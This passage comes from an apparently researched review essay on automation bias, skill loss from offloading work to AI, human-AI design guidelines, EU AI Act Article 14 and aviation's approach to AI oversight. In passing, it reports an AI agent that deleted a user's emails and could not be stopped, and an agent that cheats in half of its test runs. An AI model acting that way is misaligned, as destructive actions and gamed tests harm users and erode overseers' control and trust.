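Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI arrived continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, but three years is long enough for a lasting loss of skill to show. The Polish decline therefore looks more like a local or temporary effect than something that happens wherever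 doctors use AI.

### Learning to program with AI

Experienced doctors can fall back on skills they already have, but a beginner who offloads the work may never acquire them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Both had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them that helps a program do several things at once. One group could ask a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

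The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

This matters for supervising AI, because a programmer who can't find errors will struggle to check an agent's code. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. It also measured how well people learned something new, so it isn't evidence that experienced programmers lose what they know.

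People without AI rated their own learning higher, so some people with AI may have noticed that they were learning less. This modestly supports the idea that offloading affects self-confidence as well as skill.

The pilot studies also show that it can be hard to stop people from offloading. In the first, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, which gave a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Using AI was also the easiest way to finish, so these people had not necessarily lost confidence in themselves.

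### Brain activity and essays

In a widely reported experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the effects of offloading in the brain. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Each person used the same method for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

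The ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. These differences did not fully disappear when the users wrote without ChatGPT, a lasting effect the researchers call "cognitive debt".

In their *Comment on* this study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants. They say its researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. The study's manuscript also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

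Weaker connections could reflect less attention or motivation, so they do not prove a loss of ability. The search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people with no tool, which counts against the claim that more outside help creates more debt. Quoting is also a poor test of learning, because people remember less of sentences they didn't write.

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the researchers ask people not to describe their findings with phrases such as "brain damage" or "LLMs make you stop thinking". The study gives little support to the second premise.

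### Confidence and critical thinking

Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59 percent of them, for instance by checking an answer against another source. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 5.

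Each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task was associated with half the odds of thinking critically about it, while each additional point of people's confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 percent higher odds. For someone with a 50 percent chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a chance of about 33 percent. One point less confidence in herself, with her confidence in the AI unchanged, would correspond to about 44 percent.

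This roughly fits the third premise, although the survey measured how people used AI, not how often they chose to use it. Some participants said they accepted an AI's output by default because they doubted their own ability to do the task, such as writing a legal letter. General trust in AI had no clear relationship with critical thinking after the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

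The survey can't show whether confidence or critical thinking came first. People who check an AI's work carefully may become more confident in themselves and less confident in the AI because of what they find. People who are confident in their abilities may also be more willing to describe what they do as critical thinking.

Gilbert's reminder experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed people's confidence and then saw their choices change. But a reminder is much simpler than an AI. The study of drivers is evidence against the third premise, since heavier GPS users did not rate their sense of direction lower.

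Each premise therefore has some support, but from different people doing different tasks. Fan's review of studies of general AI assistants includes no large-scale study that links records of how individuals used AI to their later ability without it. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and measure their practice, skill, self-confidence and reliance.

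### When offloading helps

Offloading can also free time and effort for better uses. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people reported spending less effort gathering information and more verifying it. A doctor who no longer has to search for every small growth could in principle focus more on deciding what each one is.

Shen and Tamkin used this idea when they designed their experiment. In a pilot, people without AI got stuck on details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers gave hints about these details in the main study to let participants spend their effort on the new library.

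But some effort is part of learning. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but learning last longer, such as having to recall an answer or correct one's own mistakes. So whether AI harms learning should depend on which difficulties it removes.

Trials that test people without AI after they have used it have had very different results. Fan compares several of these trials, including those by Bastani and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, Liu and colleagues, and Barcaui.

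| Trial | People | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students in all | An ordinary GPT-4 tutor | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | A tutor that gave hints, not solutions | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | An assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | An assistant | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
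| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |

A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group, and a loss of 0.42 would leave them ahead of about 34 percent. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who gained most used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

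High scores on practice problems done with AI did not mean that students had learned more. In Bastani's study, students who used the ordinary AI tutor did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but worse in the exam. Students whose tutor gave hints did 127 percent better in practice, but no better in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin's recordings show similar differences between programmers who all had the same assistant.

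| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
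| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and scored 26 points higher. But these groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning, or better programmers to begin with.

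*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) examined the same problem with coding agents, accounting for people's background ability. Users who automatically accepted more of an agent's changes understood the code less well than those who reviewed each file. Exploratory prompts were also associated with lower understanding than technical ones, perhaps because people who already understood the code could ask more precise questions.

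Requiring more effort from students does not always help them. Fan describes a trial of 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues found that they revised their work less often after prompts to reflect than after direct feedback. Combining the two worked best. Novices given only prompts to reflect may not know what to do with them.

AI can also judge a person's own attempt instead of producing the answer. In a trial with 968 participants, Kumar and colleagues had AI evaluate and guide people practising empathic communication. The people it guided improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

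Teachers and employers can choose tools that give hints or feedback, but a person in a hurry can usually get a full answer from another chatbot. People can also click through the hints without thinking about them.

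## Design rules and law: what was carried over to AI

The designer of an AI tool decides whether it gives people hints or full answers, and what information it gives them about its mistakes. Lee and See advised designers on such choices in 2004, and Microsoft published guidelines for AI products in 2019. The European Union has since passed a law that mentions automation bias.

### From appropriate trust to eighteen guidelines

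Lee and See call their advice tentative. They tell designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, because it is easy to make people trust a system more without improving it. In studies they review, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy.

Designers should instead explain what the automation is for, reveal intermediate results so that operators can follow how it works, and show how well it has performed and how its performance depends on the situation. A display for the tank controller in the earlier example would give separate success rates for steady and unsteady inflow.

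Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm could give better results than a complex one that is so hard to understand that people misuse it. They also advise employers to pay attention to what staff tell each other about a system. In one experiment, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled the effect.

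Amershi, Weld and colleagues wrote *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) for "AI-infused systems", products in which learned models supply features the user sees directly. They collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 ideas and kept 20. They dropped "build trust" because it was too vague to design for.

Eleven members of the team then tried the rules on 13 products and cut the list to 18. They folded "informing the user when to take control" into a broader guideline, partly because they found few examples of it. This rule matters a great deal in a cockpit or a partly automated car, but the team studied products such as email filters and photo organisers, where nobody has to take over in an emergency.

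Next, 49 design practitioners searched 20 popular products, including voice assistants and music recommenders, for examples of each guideline. After corrections, the count was 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline, 277 in which it broke one and 89 in between. In another 106 cases, the practitioners thought the guideline did not apply. Products often failed to make clear how well the system works or why it did what it did.

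This test shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but not that people rely more sensibly on products that follow them. One music app followed the guideline on making mistakes clear by introducing its suggestions with "we think you'll like". Listeners can tell from this phrase that a suggestion may be wrong but not how often, which is enough for songs but not for medical advice.

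### A legal duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but a hiring tool that uses one could be. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, who put a system on the market, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

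- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

The second duty is only to make awareness possible, and awareness may not change behaviour much. When the students in Skitka's study learned about automation bias and how to avoid it, they still followed 43 percent of the aid's wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as before. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a Tesla president who missed motorway exits while testing Autopilot in 2016 because he was busy with emails and calls, and who admitted in an email that this was "not a recommended use".

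In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty is hard to enforce and that the law, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and the software company can't change that. The Act's article also covers only excessive reliance. It includes no duty to warn people about rejecting good advice, as the British arbitrators did when they overruled the mammogram AI on 93 women who had cancer.

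The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka's pairs of students, who worked side by side, made as many errors as people working alone. Separate checks could prevent two people from relying on each other, but both may still defer to the computer.

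No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The list covers fields such as employment, education and migration, and the general starting date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

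### Can a chatbot's maker follow the rules?

The table compares the closest rules in the three documents.

| Subject | Lee and See | Amershi and colleagues | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past performance | Show the automation's record | Help users understand how often the system makes mistakes | Enable people to understand its capacities and limitations |
| Context | Show how its record depends on the situation | Limit the service when the user's goals are unclear | Enable people to detect unexpected performance |
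| Control | Give automation the final say in some urgent decisions | Make the system easy to dismiss and correct | Enable people to override and stop it |

An autopilot does only a few jobs, such as holding an altitude and following a course, so its maker can describe its record fairly simply. A chatbot's maker would need a record for every kind of question. The maker would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95 percent sure that the chatbot is wrong less than 1 percent of the time on one kind of question. For 500 kinds (an invented number), someone would have to check 150,000 answers, and then repeat the checks for the next model.

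Testing alone is not enough for an autopilot either. Showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million flights would take about three million flights without one. Aircraft makers therefore also analyse the design, breaking down the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that this method may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

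A chatbot's maker can therefore publish its test results, but they may be a poor guide to how well the chatbot will answer a particular user's question. A company that uses the same model only to answer questions about its tax software is in a better position because it can test the model on a few hundred typical questions, tell customers the result, and repeat the test when the model changes.

Limits are also hard to state. The autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent, so the crew at least knew that it was no longer flying the plane. A chatbot asked about something beyond its knowledge may invent an answer in its usual confident tone. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, makes the same complaint about AI in aviation. Microsoft's guideline on context doesn't solve this, because a chatbot can interpret a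 request correctly and still give a wrong answer.

A maker can more easily provide a way to stop the system. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails would have failed Article 14's requirement, if the law had applied to it, because she could not stop it from her phone. But Lee and See's advice shows that people should not always override a system when they can, and training tells them when not to. Pilots can physically disobey a TCAS instruction, but since Überlingen the procedures have stressed that they should not manoeuvre against one.

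### What aviation has besides rules

An aviation authority has to certify an airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. The airline's pilots then train and pass tests on that type of aircraft. Crews can report problems, and independent investigators publish their findings after a serious accident.

Certification lets someone other than the manufacturer reject a system before the public depends on it. A developer can release an ordinary chatbot without comparable approval, and its users need no training. Kahn and colleagues point out that even drivers can receive new assistance features through a software update that comes with written notes but no exam. They recommend standards for what users must understand, but their study of Boeing and Airbus cockpits found that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

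Type training has gaps too, such as those investigators found after Überlingen and Air France 447. But because certification and training both apply to a particular type of aircraft, an airline knows which pilots need new training when an authority finds such a gap. A chatbot's developer can replace the model without knowing which users have learned habits that no longer suit it.

Incident reports help only if somebody acts on them in time. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, a Japanese airliner's crew had followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and other crews had mishandled the loss of airspeed readings before Air France 447. But after both crashes, investigators could recommend specific changes to training and procedures, and authorities adopted several of them.

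The unverified public complaints about AI agents described earlier are a poor substitute for such reports. A developer can count its users' conversations but often can't tell which answers were wrong, whereas an airline usually finds out when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude. The AI Act has a section on sharing information about serious incidents, but developers will never learn of many harmful answers.

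### European aviation's proposals for AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

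EASA's plan for AI in aviation distinguishes four levels by how the system works with people.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

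At Level 3B, the highest, people can't override the AI's decisions. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. But EASA is already working on guidance for Level 3, including operations with no human present. It released a draft concept paper in June (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August.

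The proposed rules limit how safety-critical an AI system may be at first. They also require developers to define the conditions it will work in, to show that its training and test data represent those conditions, and to monitor it in service. A certified system may not learn while in use. Developers may retrain it separately but must document each update. These rules make Lee and See's advice on past performance easier to follow, because the performance record covers one fixed version in known conditions.

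EASA recognises that operators may trust AI too little as well as too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This comes closer to Bainbridge's concerns than the wording of Article 14 does.

However, one of EASA's principles could be risky. Under it, tools used by approved organisations may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A person who has seen a thousand correct outputs may not check the next one fully. Anthropic's testers could formally refuse each command, yet they approved 86 percent of the dangerous ones. An authority would need to test both the tool and the people who verify its output.

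The European Cockpit Association wants people to remain the only decision-makers and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems. These demands partly conflict, because authorities already certify autopilots and flight computers that act without asking the pilot each time.

### Does "trust" fit AI?

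None of Microsoft's 18 guidelines uses the word "trust", and neither does Article 14, which refers to relying on a system's output. Some philosophers think this is the right choice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) explains their view that real trust depends on the other party's good will or sense of obligation. On their view, AI has neither, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but can't truly trust it.

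Lee and See had raised a version of this problem in 2004, when they warned that automation has no intentions of its own and proposed looking to its designers' intentions instead. This works well for a temperature controller but less well for a learned model, because a developer may want an agent to do honest work and still produce one that cheats in half of its test runs. The agent's behavior therefore has to be measured even when the designers' intentions are known.

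People do speak of trusting AI, even if the philosophers are right about what trust ought to mean. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They also argue that trust in AI can be a judgement about a system's ability or its morality, a willingness to rely on it, or the act of relying on it. It also varies between people, systems and situations. In a survey of 48,340 people, respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than to trust generative AI or AI for managing staff.

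People may rely on an AI more or less than their stated trust suggests. Some say they trust an AI but don't use it. In a cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. A developer who asks customers only whether they trust its product could therefore miss both misuse and disuse.

Everett and colleagues also report the concern that calling an AI "trustworthy" may make it seem like an agent that can take the blame, and draw attention away from the company that made it. This is a good reason for safety rules to say "reliable" or "tested" instead, since their claims are about the product. Researchers still need a word for the user's attitude, which affects how people act even if it rests on a mistake about machines.

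Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, trace some of the confusion to two popular definitions. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Wisniewski and colleagues connect the two by saying that people weigh how trustworthy a system seems against what they expect to happen without it, then decide whether to use it.

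A driver may know exactly how good her navigation system is and still be wrong to follow it, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads. Showing her the system's past performance would not correct this mistake unless she also knew how often she finds the faster route herself. None of the three documents tells designers to show people how well they do without the machine.
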